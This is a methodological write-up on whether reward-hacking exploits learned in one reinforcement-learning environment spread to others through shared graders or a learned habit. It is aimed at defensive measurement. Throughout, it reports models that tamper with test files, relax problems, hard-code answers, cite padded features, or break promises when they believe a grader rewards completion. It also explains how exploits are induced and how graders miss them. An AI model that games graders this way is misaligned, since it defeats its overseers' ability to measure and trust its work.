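# Measuring exploit transfer between training environments with shared and independent graders

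## Graders, exploits and the two reasons an exploit can spread

Exploit transfer occurs when an AI model learns a way of cheating in one training environment and then uses it in another. It arises in reinforcement learning, which developers of large language models apply after a model has learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring is imperfect, so a model can learn to produce outputs that score well without doing the task. If the same trick later appears in other tasks, the cause may be the scoring programs or the model. No published study has yet separated the two by varying the scoring and the task independently, and existing studies change only one factor at a time.

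An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools, instructions and grader that developers use to train or test a model on them. Developers now routinely train a model on many environments at once. The chip maker NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 environments and 37 datasets, covering mathematics, programming, safety, long documents, puzzles and tool use, after finding that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. In the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training system sends each output to the scoring program for its environment. The pipeline in *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds scientific tasks from code repositories, produced 97,659 training environments after automatic filtering. Three researchers reviewed a random sample of 600 tasks by hand.

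### What a grader consists of

The grader is everything that turns a model's output into a reward. A coding task shows most of its parts. In the software-engineering stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, each attempt runs in an isolated container holding a code repository with a reported bug or request. The model works through the code, writes a patch, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 based on ground-truth tests. The grader includes those tests, the harness (the software that runs the model's output, executes the tests and reports the result), and a rule that converts the result into a number. (NVIDIA's engineers instead use "harness" for the scaffold of tools through which a model acts.) Each part can be wrong on its own. For example, there may be too few tests to catch a faulty program, or the harness can report success when the tests never checked the program.

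Other tasks have no tests to run. One of NVIDIA's environments asks the model to follow complex user instructions and computes the reward from a predetermined rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Most systems of this kind apply the rubric with a judge, a language model that scores outputs. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judge's scores become a single number, and the judge is usually one fixed model that researchers treat as an implementation detail.

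The rubric and the judge are separate components, and *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) takes the rubrics as given and studies only the verifiers that apply them ("verifier" is the field's common word for a grader or its deciding part). Where an exploit can transfer depends on which component has the flaw. A criterion missing from the rubric for a legal-research task affects only the tasks that use that rubric, but a judge that gives credit for a confident tone has that weakness in every environment it scores.

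### Proxy reward, gold check and exploit

A grader's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for an objective that developers care about but cannot measure directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a proxy gap, Δ(x, y), as the true value of output y on prompt x minus its proxy reward. They find such a gap in all the common kinds of grader. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many considerations to one score. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into its scores, and a unit test checks only the outcome, not how the model reached it. Where Δ is strongly negative, the grader rewards work that has little value.

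Finding those outputs takes a gold check, a more reliable test of the intended task that the model never sees and that plays no part in the reward. Gold checks often take a lot of resources to run, since a reliable test that took few would normally have been the grader. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a gold check that is easy to run. The model receives some numbers and a target and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and reaches the target. It works in two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 when the test file reports success. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only when the expression is right for the original numbers and target.

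An exploit is an output that the grader rewards even though it fails the intended task. In *Countdown-Code*, this means a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Models there exploited the grader in two ways, by tampering with the test or by relaxing the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model first trained on another model's worked examples, a few of which cheated, tampered with the test in nearly all of its exploits. A 3-billion-parameter model that went straight into reinforcement learning relaxed the problem in all of its exploits.

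This definition depends on outcomes, not intent, so it covers a good-faith program with a bug that weak tests miss as well as a tampered one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the neutral term "accepted errors" for such outputs. They do harm whatever their origin, because as a model produces them more often, average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls. Origin does matter when measuring a habit of cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on other coding benchmarks, they did not count every program that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones as a cheat, because ordinary bugs produce the same pattern.

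Many of the relevant experiments train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generates a group of answers to each prompt (16 in *Nemotron 3 Super*), and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts 4 of 16 answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

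An exploit among those four accepted answers gets the same positive weight as a correct solution. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

### A shared flaw or a learned habit

An exploit that a model learns in one environment, the source, may then appear in another, the target. One explanation is that the target's grader has the same flaw. This can happen when both environments run the same harness or send their outputs to the same judge, so the same exploit works in both. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a small-scale case in two suites of tasks for software agents. If the tests in a task template ignore a harmful side effect, the same faulty tests grade every run of that template, and the error is systematic.

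The other explanation places the cause in the model, which training may have taught to look for flaws anywhere, so that it tries to satisfy even an unfamiliar grader without doing the task. Wang and colleagues call this portable proxy optimisation. Khalifa and colleagues argue for it because their models cheated in one way during training and in a different way on an outside benchmark, which suggests to them that the models generalised a "disposition" rather than a technique.

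If a model is not trained in the target environment, the target's grader cannot cause it to attempt an exploit there, because the grader scores the output only after the model has produced it. A flaw shared with the training environment's grader therefore affects only whether the attempt earns a reward. The attempt itself must come from a tendency the model already had, though this may be as narrow as a response to a familiar-looking test file. If training includes the target, the shared flaw also makes the exploit more frequent, because each rewarded attempt makes another more likely.

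The two causes can also work together. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small network (about 100,000 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, their grader accepted the right answer and exactly one designated wrong answer. This kept the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts, constant while they varied how many problems shared the *same* wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, and true accuracy was 84%.

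The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied widely. Five ended below the starting share, and one ended at 56%. The result was much clearer under GRPO. When the wrong answer was the same for all problems, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by an average of 66 percentage points.

The effect occurs because all 64 problems update the same parameters. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem tends to raise its probability on the others, while rejecting it lowers that probability. A wrong answer that is accepted on one problem and rejected on the other 63 therefore becomes less likely. Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the network, with the same starting point and number of training steps, and the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer made a difference. The grader's flaw was as widespread as before, but nothing learned on one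 problem could affect the others. The amplification therefore required both a common grading error and a model in which learning transferred between problems.

It is not yet known how far this holds for large models. The researchers planted the wrong answers themselves, a shared error in their setting is the same two-digit string each time, and whether training suppressed or amplified a rarely accepted error depended on the learning rate. They suggest, but have not tested, that tampering with a test file resembles their shared case because it works on every task, while a gap in one program's test suite resembles the scattered case.

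### Why the remedies differ

A flaw in a shared component should be repaired in that component, which fixes it for every environment that uses it. Li and colleagues compared two patches to a grader that removed equal numbers of accepted wrong answers. True accuracy after training was 98.7% when the patch removed the wrong answer common to all problems and 90.9% when it removed scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. (A control model without shared parameters showed a gap of 6 points, so sharing does not explain the whole effect.) The proxy reward stayed above 97% under both patches, so the training curves would not have revealed the problem. Such repairs can also be simple. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of interventions on a model's internal representations, acknowledges that restricting an agent's permissions on the unit tests is generally simpler.

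If the model has learned a habit of cheating, repairing one harness removes one exploit, and the model may find another in a grader that nobody has examined. The remedy then has to change what the model learns in training. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, roughly 1.2% of the about 15,600 worked examples used before reinforcement learning contained cheating. Removing those examples kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalizing detected cheating during reinforcement learning held the rate below 20% and let true performance keep improving. Instructions that forbade changes to the tests also suppressed cheating, but under the stricter wording the model stopped solving the task altogether.

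The two remedies overlap, because the penalty is itself a change to the grader. A grader that withholds reward from an exploit from the start also prevents training from teaching it. Repairing the grader after training doesn't change the model. The repair can reduce rewarded cheating in the target to zero while the model keeps trying to cheat, so a developer who looks only at rewards would wrongly conclude that it had stopped.

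### One hundred environments and five graders

Environments with varied tasks can still share graders. Suppose a training mix has 100 environments and five graders, each serving 20 environments, and each grader independently has a 10% chance of accepting a certain class of exploit. On average, 10 environments are open to the exploit, the same number as if each environment had its own grader, but the spread around that average is wider. With 100 independent graders, the chance that 20 or more environments are open is about 0.2%. With five graders, environments are open in blocks of 20, so there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none are open and a 41% chance that at least 20 are.

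The same count affects any test of transfer. Whichever environment serves as the source, 19 of the other 99 use its grader. An exploit that earns reward in all 20 may rely on a single flaw in their shared grader, even though it appears to transfer widely.

In reliability engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when parts that should back each other up fail together from a single cause, as two emergency pumps do when both depend on one power line. Similarly, a common-mode error among graders is one that several of them make together because of a shared component or a shared weakness. Two judges from different companies may have no component in common and still both overrate long answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites earlier work that found correlated errors in panels of language-model judges and attributed them partly to shared traces of training. Five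 graders may therefore amount to fewer than five independent checks.

*Agent World Model* (2026) shows that a large collection can have diverse environments but uniform grading. Its developers generated 1,000 synthetic environments, compared their code pair by pair and found no structurally duplicated functions between any two. During training, a language-model judge assigned the reward with the help of code-based checks. To examine the judging, the developers had three judge models score 100 recorded attempts five times each. Repeated scoring can reveal random error, but not a mistake that all three judges make every time.

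## The crossed design: varying the grader and the task separately

To tell a shared flaw from a learned habit, an experimenter has to change the grader while keeping the tasks fixed, and vice versa. Statisticians call this a crossed design. In an ordinary training mix, the two tend to change together because each set of tasks comes with the usual grader for its domain, so the experimenter has to build the missing combinations.

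### Levels of grader overlap

Two environments can share up to eight grading components: the tests, the reward code (the program that calls the other parts and returns a number), the harness, the container it runs in, the judge model, the judge's prompt, the rubric, and the aggregation rule that combines several scores into one. The table is ordered from most overlap to least.

| Level of overlap | What the environments have in common | Example |
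|---|---|---|
| Identical grader | Every component | One judge applying one general rubric to all answers |
| Same pipeline | Everything except the tests or rubric items for each task | Two sets of programming problems in one harness |
| One major part | A harness or a judge, with the rest different | One judge model with two prompts and two rubrics |
| Related parts | No identical component, but a common origin | Two judges from the same model family |
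| Nothing shared | No common component and no known common origin | Unit tests in one environment, an unrelated judge in the other |

This ordering is only partial. One pair of environments may share a harness and another pair a judge, and which overlap matters more depends on the exploit. Tampering with test files depends on the container and the harness, whereas a confident tone works only on a judge. Overlap is therefore best recorded separately for each component and each class of exploit.

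Related parts in two graders are easy to overlook, because inspecting the code doesn't reveal the relation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained each one five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. They then had one reward model pick the best of several sampled answers and the others score its choice. Reward models from a different pretraining run scored the chosen answers significantly lower than those from the same run did. Graders from the same pretraining run thus tended to overrate the same answers, and their validation accuracy didn't show this.

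### The four cells

The smallest crossed design has two sets of tasks and two graders, which makes four test conditions, or cells. A model learns the exploit in the source environment, and the experimenter then measures its behavior in all four cells. "Same tasks" should mean unseen problems from the source's task set, since the model may have memorized its answers to the training problems. When the tasks are new, "same grader" in practice means the same pipeline with new tests of similar thoroughness, because tests for one problem can't score another.

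Transfer to a target is a difference between two models in that target:

transfer = exploit rate of the trained model − exploit rate of the untrained model

The subtraction matters because a model may produce the faulty outputs before any training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with a widely used test suite that accepts some wrong programs, then looked for the same errors in fresh samples from the untrained models. Of 11 recurring errors, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. Someone who examined only the trained models would have wrongly attributed these 9 errors to training.

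Now suppose the model can read the harness in every cell and, before training, attempts the exploit in 2% of its outputs in each cell. After training, the attempt rates (invented for illustration) are as follows.

| | Same grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | 62% | 22% |
| New tasks | 50% | 14% |

Replacing the grader lowers the exploit rate by 40 points on the same tasks and by 36 on new tasks, an average effect of 38 points. Replacing the tasks lowers it by 12 points under the same grader and by 8 under the independent grader, an average effect of 10. When both are replaced, the rate is still 12 points above base, which is the best evidence in the table that the model carries a habit of exploiting into new environments.

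The row for new tasks is the most relevant to a training mix. Transfer to new tasks is 48 points under the familiar grader and drops by 36 points, or three quarters, under an independent one. A developer who had tested the new tasks only with the familiar grader could easily have mistaken all 48 points for a general habit.

Whether the grader and the task appear to interact depends on the scale. In percentage points, the grader effect is 4 points larger on the same tasks than on new ones, which suggests an interaction. In terms of odds (the chance of an attempt divided by the chance of no attempt), the familiar grader multiplies the odds by 5.8 on the same tasks and by 6.1 on new ones, so the interaction nearly vanishes and changes direction. A rate near 0 or 100% also has little room to move closer to that limit. For that reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*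 (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports differences in log-odds, with a small correction that keeps the value finite when a behavior never or always occurs.

The choice of scale matters even more when the cells have different base rates. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two increases are similar in percentage points (22.5 and 24.1), but the odds of sycophancy rose 2.5-fold and the odds of code gaming rose 9-fold. A report of transfer should give the base rate for each cell so that readers can calculate both the point change and the odds ratio.

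Li and colleagues provide a small precedent for crossing two factors. They trained their very small network while varying the number of problems on which the grader accepted the same wrong answer and, separately, the number of wrong answers it accepted, each over an eightfold range. The first factor explained 43% of the variance in how far training shifted the odds towards wrong answers, and the second, the false-positive rate, explained 12%. However, both factors were properties of the grader, and the tasks stayed the same.

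### When the model cannot see the grader

The 38-point grader effect is possible only because the model in the example can read the harness and respond to it. In many environments it can't. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, gave their coding models the problem statement and nothing about the tests or the weaknesses of the grader. Without some sign of which grader is in use, only the acceptance of a model's first attempts can differ:

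success rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that the grader accepts

Suppose a model attempts an exploit in 50% of its outputs in each of two environments. If the hidden grader in the first environment accepts 90% of the attempts, the success rate is 45%. If the hidden grader in the second accepts 10%, the success rate is 5%. This 40-point gap is about as large as the grader effect in the earlier example, even though the model behaves identically in both environments. The habit transferred completely, but an experimenter who recorded only successes would conclude that it had mostly failed to transfer.

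When the grader is hidden from the model, the experimenter can run the model once and score the same outputs with both graders. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, proposes scoring each recorded run once with the grader that the model trained on and once with a panel of graders it never encountered. This measures the difference in acceptance without resampling noise, but it can't detect a difference in attempts because both scores come from the same runs. If the experimenter runs the model separately for each grader, the attempt rates should agree apart from sampling error. A clear disagreement means that information about the grader has reached the model, perhaps through an error message or a file in the container.

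A model can also act on a belief about its grader that nothing in the environment supports. Højmark and colleagues took a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise not to use a certain tool. The copy taught that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise in 87% of runs, and the other copy in 9%. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

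The same researchers found that training a model to cheat strengthens this response. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percentage points before such training to 86 after it. If two cells differ slightly in how their prompts hint at grading, the difference may therefore barely affect the untrained model but shift the trained one a lot. Subtracting the untrained model's rate as a base rate would not remove that error, so the prompts themselves have to match.

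Success rates also leave out failed attempts. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on LeetCode problems, which are harder than those in their main coding benchmark, and found that between 10% and 14% of the outputs that passed the visible tests were cheats. The share was higher on the main benchmark, and they attribute the difference to the difficulty of carrying out a cheat on harder problems. But because the measure counts only outputs that passed, the models may have tried to cheat just as often on LeetCode and failed more.

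An overall score may be even more misleading. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by citing the features that determined them. One flawed grader rewarded any set of features sufficient to determine the outcome and did not penalize irrelevant ones, and the model learned to cite nearly everything. It kept doing so on real policies it had never seen. Its precision, the share of cited features that were relevant, was 0.702, tied for the lowest of any variant. Yet it had the highest combined score for precision and recall (0.779), because citing nearly everything happened to score well on those policies. The researchers found the transfer by looking at what the model cited.

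Attempts and successes describe the model when it enters the target environment, before it trains there. A third outcome, relearning speed, is the number of further training steps before the exploit rate reaches a preset level. During this training, even a hidden flaw can influence behavior. In one experiment by Beigi and colleagues, 80 steps of training on the gold check reduced an established exploit to 3% of outputs. After the flawed grader was restored, the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, while the original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate.

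A test of attempts or successes at the 3% stage would have found almost nothing. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of a lasting habit, because the original model had received no reinforcement learning on coding, and general practice could account for some of the speed. A model trained for the same number of steps on an honest reward would be a better comparison. The exploit also returned in its source environment, so the result concerns retention. To measure transfer, the experimenter would have to time relearning in a different target environment.

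### Control runs

Reinforcement learning changes a model even when the grader works perfectly, so comparing against the untrained model is not enough. The design also needs models trained on the source tasks for the same number of steps with other rewards.

An honest-reward control trains on the gold check itself. Arunkumar and colleagues could run one because a program computes the exact answer in their setting. Their starting model scored 0.731 on policies it had not trained on. Two runs with the exact reward reached an average of 0.871, while two runs with the flawed grader that ignored padding ended at an average of 0.653. The flaw therefore lowered the final score by 0.218, nearly three times the 0.078 drop from the starting model. The same comparison applies to attempt rates. If honest training raised the attempt rate in the cell with nothing in common from 2% to 5%, only 9 of the 12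 points in the earlier example could come from learning the exploit.

A random-reward control, meant to show what the updates do when the reward carries no information, is a poor placebo because random rewards can improve performance. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they raised one mathematics model's benchmark accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but the likeliest explanation is that random updates can strengthen tendencies a model already has, which might include a tendency to cheat.

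The results of random-reward training also vary greatly between runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model 16 times with random rewards on answers that another checkpoint had generated. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. A single random-reward run is therefore very weak evidence, and the control needs to use the same model family as the main experiment.

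The most direct comparison is a repaired-grader control, which keeps the tasks and the pipeline the same and removes only the flaw in the grader. Zhang's experiment comes close to this. It trained two groups of models on the same 250 short Python problems, with the same five seeds and 400 steps. One group was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 per problem. The group with fewer tests collected 8.37 points more reward, but on unseen problems the group with more tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. At this scale, the flaw inflated the reward but did little measurable harm to ability.

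Zhang replaced the original tests with a larger set, and the two sets had no test in common on 313 of 378 problems, so strictly speaking this was a switch to a better grader rather than a repair. A repair can also lower the exploit rate by making the environment harder to work in, so it helps to report honest performance as well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports both. Hardening its environments cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success stayed at about 83%.

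### Separating the grader from the domain and the prompt

Environments that share a grader usually share much else. Two coding environments that use the same harness may also have the same programming language, similar instructions and the same answer format, while a mathematics environment with a judge differs in all of these. If an exploit spreads between the coding environments but not to mathematics, the shared harness is only one of several possible reasons.

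Prompt format alone can have a large effect. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in a set of mathematics prompts with random text and trained a model on them with random rewards. They kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem in one condition and removed it in the other. The model started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems in both. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%, while no evaluation in any run without it went above 23%. The wording around the task evidently determined which existing abilities the training could strengthen, and the same could well be true of a tendency to cheat. A crossed experiment should therefore use the same instructions and answer format in every cell, or vary them as a separate factor.

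The graders' flaws also have to be equally easy to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a word-guessing game while a file containing the solution was in the file system, at one of six levels of concealment. Two of the five models used the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at any harder level. If the source grader's flaw is in plain view and the independent grader's is well concealed, a comparison of the two will reflect the difference in concealment as well as overlap.

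Li and colleagues found another confound in the model's starting tendencies. In their main experiment, each condition had its own starting model, which had seen a few examples of the wrong answers that its grader would later accept. Wrong answers then rose gradually as the grader accepted the same one on more problems. When the researchers instead used one starting model for all conditions and changed only the grader, training suppressed the common wrong answer unless the grader accepted it on all 64 problems. The gradual rise had depended on the separate starting models. All four cells should therefore test copies of a single trained model, and control runs should start from the same checkpoint as the main run.

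Some studies avoid most of these problems by replacing a single component. For example, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the judge and kept the prompts, responses, rubrics and aggregation rule the same. Keeping the grader and changing the task takes more work, because researchers have to move a harness or judge to a different domain without also moving the old prompt format.

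Models may also cheat more under one grader than another, regardless of which one they trained on. Suppose they attempt an exploit 15 percentage points more often under grader A than under grader B. The measured effect of a familiar grader will then be 15 points too high for a model trained with A and 15 points too low for a model trained with B. The average of the two is correct, which is a good reason to use each grader as the source in some runs and as the independent grader in others.

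### What counts as one observation

Scoring ten thousand outputs from one trained model with one judge gives a precise rate for that model and that judge. It does not show how much the rate would change with another training run or another judge, and a general claim about transfer depends on that. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a study of pretraining data, appropriately treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication and later checkpoints of that run as repeated measurements of it.

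Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of ignoring this. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the average number of outputs in a cluster, such as a training run, and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same cluster. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. With four training runs of 2,500 outputs each and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is about 251, and the 10,000 outputs are worth about 40. If the correlation is perfect, each cluster counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.

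In Zhang's data, a detailed audit found that 47.57% of the 2,821 wrong or doubtful programs rewarded by the weak tests were actually wrong. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 49%. But they cluster by task, and allowing for this widens the interval to between 36.4% and 60.5%, about what 66 independent programs would give.

With few clusters, the usual corrections for clustering give standard errors that are too small. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Few groups can afford 50 training runs. An exact test on paired differences avoids the underestimated standard errors, but Zhang points out that with five pairs its one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1 in 32, or about 0.031. With four pairs, the minimum is 0.0625.

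The experimenter can test one trained model in all four cells, so each training run yields its own estimate of the grader effect, and differences in how readily each run learned the exploit partly cancel. Independent graders are then often scarcer than training runs. Suppose the grader effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs and 10 points across independent graders. With five runs and one independent grader, the standard error is about 11 points (√(100/5 + 100/1)), however many outputs the experimenter collects. Doubling the number of runs reduces it only to 10.5. Testing the original five runs against five independent graders reduces it to 6.3 and requires no further training.

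Those five graders need separate origins. The 25 reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study came from only five pretraining runs, so for an exploit that depends on pretraining, they are closer to five independent graders than to 25.

Training runs can also share the software that produced them. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment in a second software framework, with two base models and several technical variations. The flawed grader lowered true performance in all ten new runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original framework. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the gap. A crossed experiment in a single framework could therefore give reasonable evidence that a familiar grader raises the exploit rate, but an estimate of the increase, such as 38 points, would need runs in a second framework before anyone relied on it.

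## Inducing the exploit and counting it in the target environment

The crossed design starts from a model that already uses an exploit in the source environment. Depending on how experimenters induce the exploit, the model acquires an instruction to follow, knowledge of a technique, or a tendency strengthened by reward. Any of these can raise the exploit rate in a target environment, so a transfer result is hard to interpret without knowing what the model acquired.

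### Ways to install an exploit

Reinforcement learning alone comes closest to ordinary training. Nobody tells the model about the flaw, and the grader rewards whatever exploits the model tries. Often the model tries too few for the reward to have much effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes roughly 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable grader. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these graders very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

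A model that never learned the exploit in the source environment can't show whether it transfers. The models that did learn it were probably more inclined to cheat from the start, which biases any comparison between models. It is also hard to predict which models will learn the exploit. EleutherAI later found that importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare outputs, was not a good measure of an exploit's probability early in training.

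A prompt can tell a model about an exploit it has not found. Khalifa and colleagues described the loophole in every training prompt for two models, which then exploited it in nearly all their outputs. When the researchers removed the description for testing, the cheating almost disappeared, because training had mostly taught the models to act on the description. A low rate in a target without the description is therefore weak evidence of how far the exploit would spread if the model had found it unaided. If the target does include the description, the prompt is one more component it shares with the source, and a high rate may only show that the model follows the prompt.

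Describing an exploit in the prompt seems to matter more than whether the prompt permits it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, Meta, 2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The system prompts described three exploits of a common Python testing framework and then requested, allowed or prohibited them. All four models learned to exploit the grader under every wording, and prohibition only delayed the cheating and modestly reduced it.

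Fine-tuning on documents about exploits puts knowledge of them in the model instead of the prompt. Another language model writes the documents, typically invented articles and reports that discuss exploits without showing a model carrying one out. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on about 70,000 such documents. When asked general questions about cheating, these models named the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. They still rarely used the exploits on coding tasks without encouragement. After reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt, both Olmo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) cheated reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to. The GPT-OSS models did learn to cheat when the training prompt also described the exploits.

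Training on documents that make claims about the model itself can also change its tendency to cheat. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated one set of documents saying that the company's model, Claude, often cheats for reward and another saying that it never does. In their largest model, the first set raised cheating on one group of tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Blatant cheating stayed rare. In another model, attempts to overwrite a test function rose from 0.02% to 0.09%, then fell to about zero after realistic further training.

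The same message can work differently in documents and in a prompt. Learning to cheat sometimes leads to wider misbehavior, and wording in a training prompt that presents exploits as compatible with good behavior can protect against this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents with a similar message and found that they did not give this protection.

Another drawback of documents for transfer experiments is that their content isn't tied to the source environment. If the documents describe flaws in a test framework that the target also uses, the model may cheat in the target without having learned anything in the source. The right baseline is the document-trained model before reinforcement learning, tested in the same target.

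Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a model to exploit directly. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Asking for exploits measures a model's ability to find them, so a test without the request is needed to measure its tendency to cheat. The first test alone would have made the two models look the same. Because these models were trained on 13 types of exploit at once, their results provide little evidence about whether a single exploit, learned from reward in one environment, would spread as far.

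Khalifa and colleagues trained most of their models on a small seed of demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations give the reward some exploit behavior to strengthen, but they may also determine which exploit the model prefers, so the honest-reward control needs the same demonstrations.

None of this matters much if an experimenter only wants to know whether an independent grader accepts a known exploit. The experimenter can then submit outputs from any source, including ones written by hand.

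### Counting exploits without trusting the grader

The grader under test can't identify the exploits it accepts, so researchers usually use hidden tests instead. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. The paper classed two of these as clear exploits, three as heuristics that solved only part of the problem, and four as honest attempts that fell short.

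Hidden tests also miss cases. Three more heuristic solutions passed all of them because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating detectors, used a judging procedure to find 20 shortcuts among 2,226 programs that had passed every hidden test.

Another option is a second grader that blocks the known exploits. EleutherAI tracked the difference between the rewards from a vulnerable grader and a secure one, but many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs. The Meta researchers count an exploit only if a detector finds one of three known techniques in the code, the flawed grader accepts the program, and a strict grader rejects it. Detection alone would include code that never ran and correct programs that didn't need the technique, while a disagreement between the graders could have an unrelated cause.

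Their strict grader replaces the harness but reuses the same test inputs, so a program that has memorized the expected answers passes both graders. Some of their Qwen models produced such programs, and the exploit count omits them. A measuring grader can therefore be independent of the other grader in one component and still share its flaw in another.

An exact gold check, like the arithmetic check in *Countdown-Code*, avoids these problems, but few realistic tasks have one. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data to build something close to it. Agents fit predictive models to tables. In two of the three kinds of task, the public test data overlap with the training data, so an agent can look up answers instead of predicting them, while a held-out set has no such overlap. On these two kinds of task, the median rise in prediction error from the public set to the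 held-out set was 1.005 in runs that judges classed as exploits and 0.012 in the rest. But 72% of the runs without an exploit also did at least slightly worse on the held-out set, so a rule that counted every drop in performance as an exploit would have misclassified them.

Experimenters can also measure transfer with tasks that no honest solution can pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with exploitable graders and tested it on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks have tests that contradict the instructions. A program can pass only by cheating or making a special case for the tests. The paper ran one group of tasks with and without the tools the model had used in training, which helps show whether the exploit depends on the familiar setting.

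The result describes behavior when honest work earns no reward, and models may cheat far less when honest work can succeed. In *EvilGenie*, nine problems had tests that were wrong or that rejected valid answers. The three agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of these problems and on 0% to 2% of the sound ones. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference is large. A rate measured on impossible tasks is therefore likely to overstate how often the exploit would appear when most tasks are solvable.

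*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants exploits in text games. A wrapper gives the agent a mock file system alongside the game. Single-player games may include a solution file or a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the agent alter what the opponent reads. Code flags each use of an exploit by a fixed rule, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behavior.

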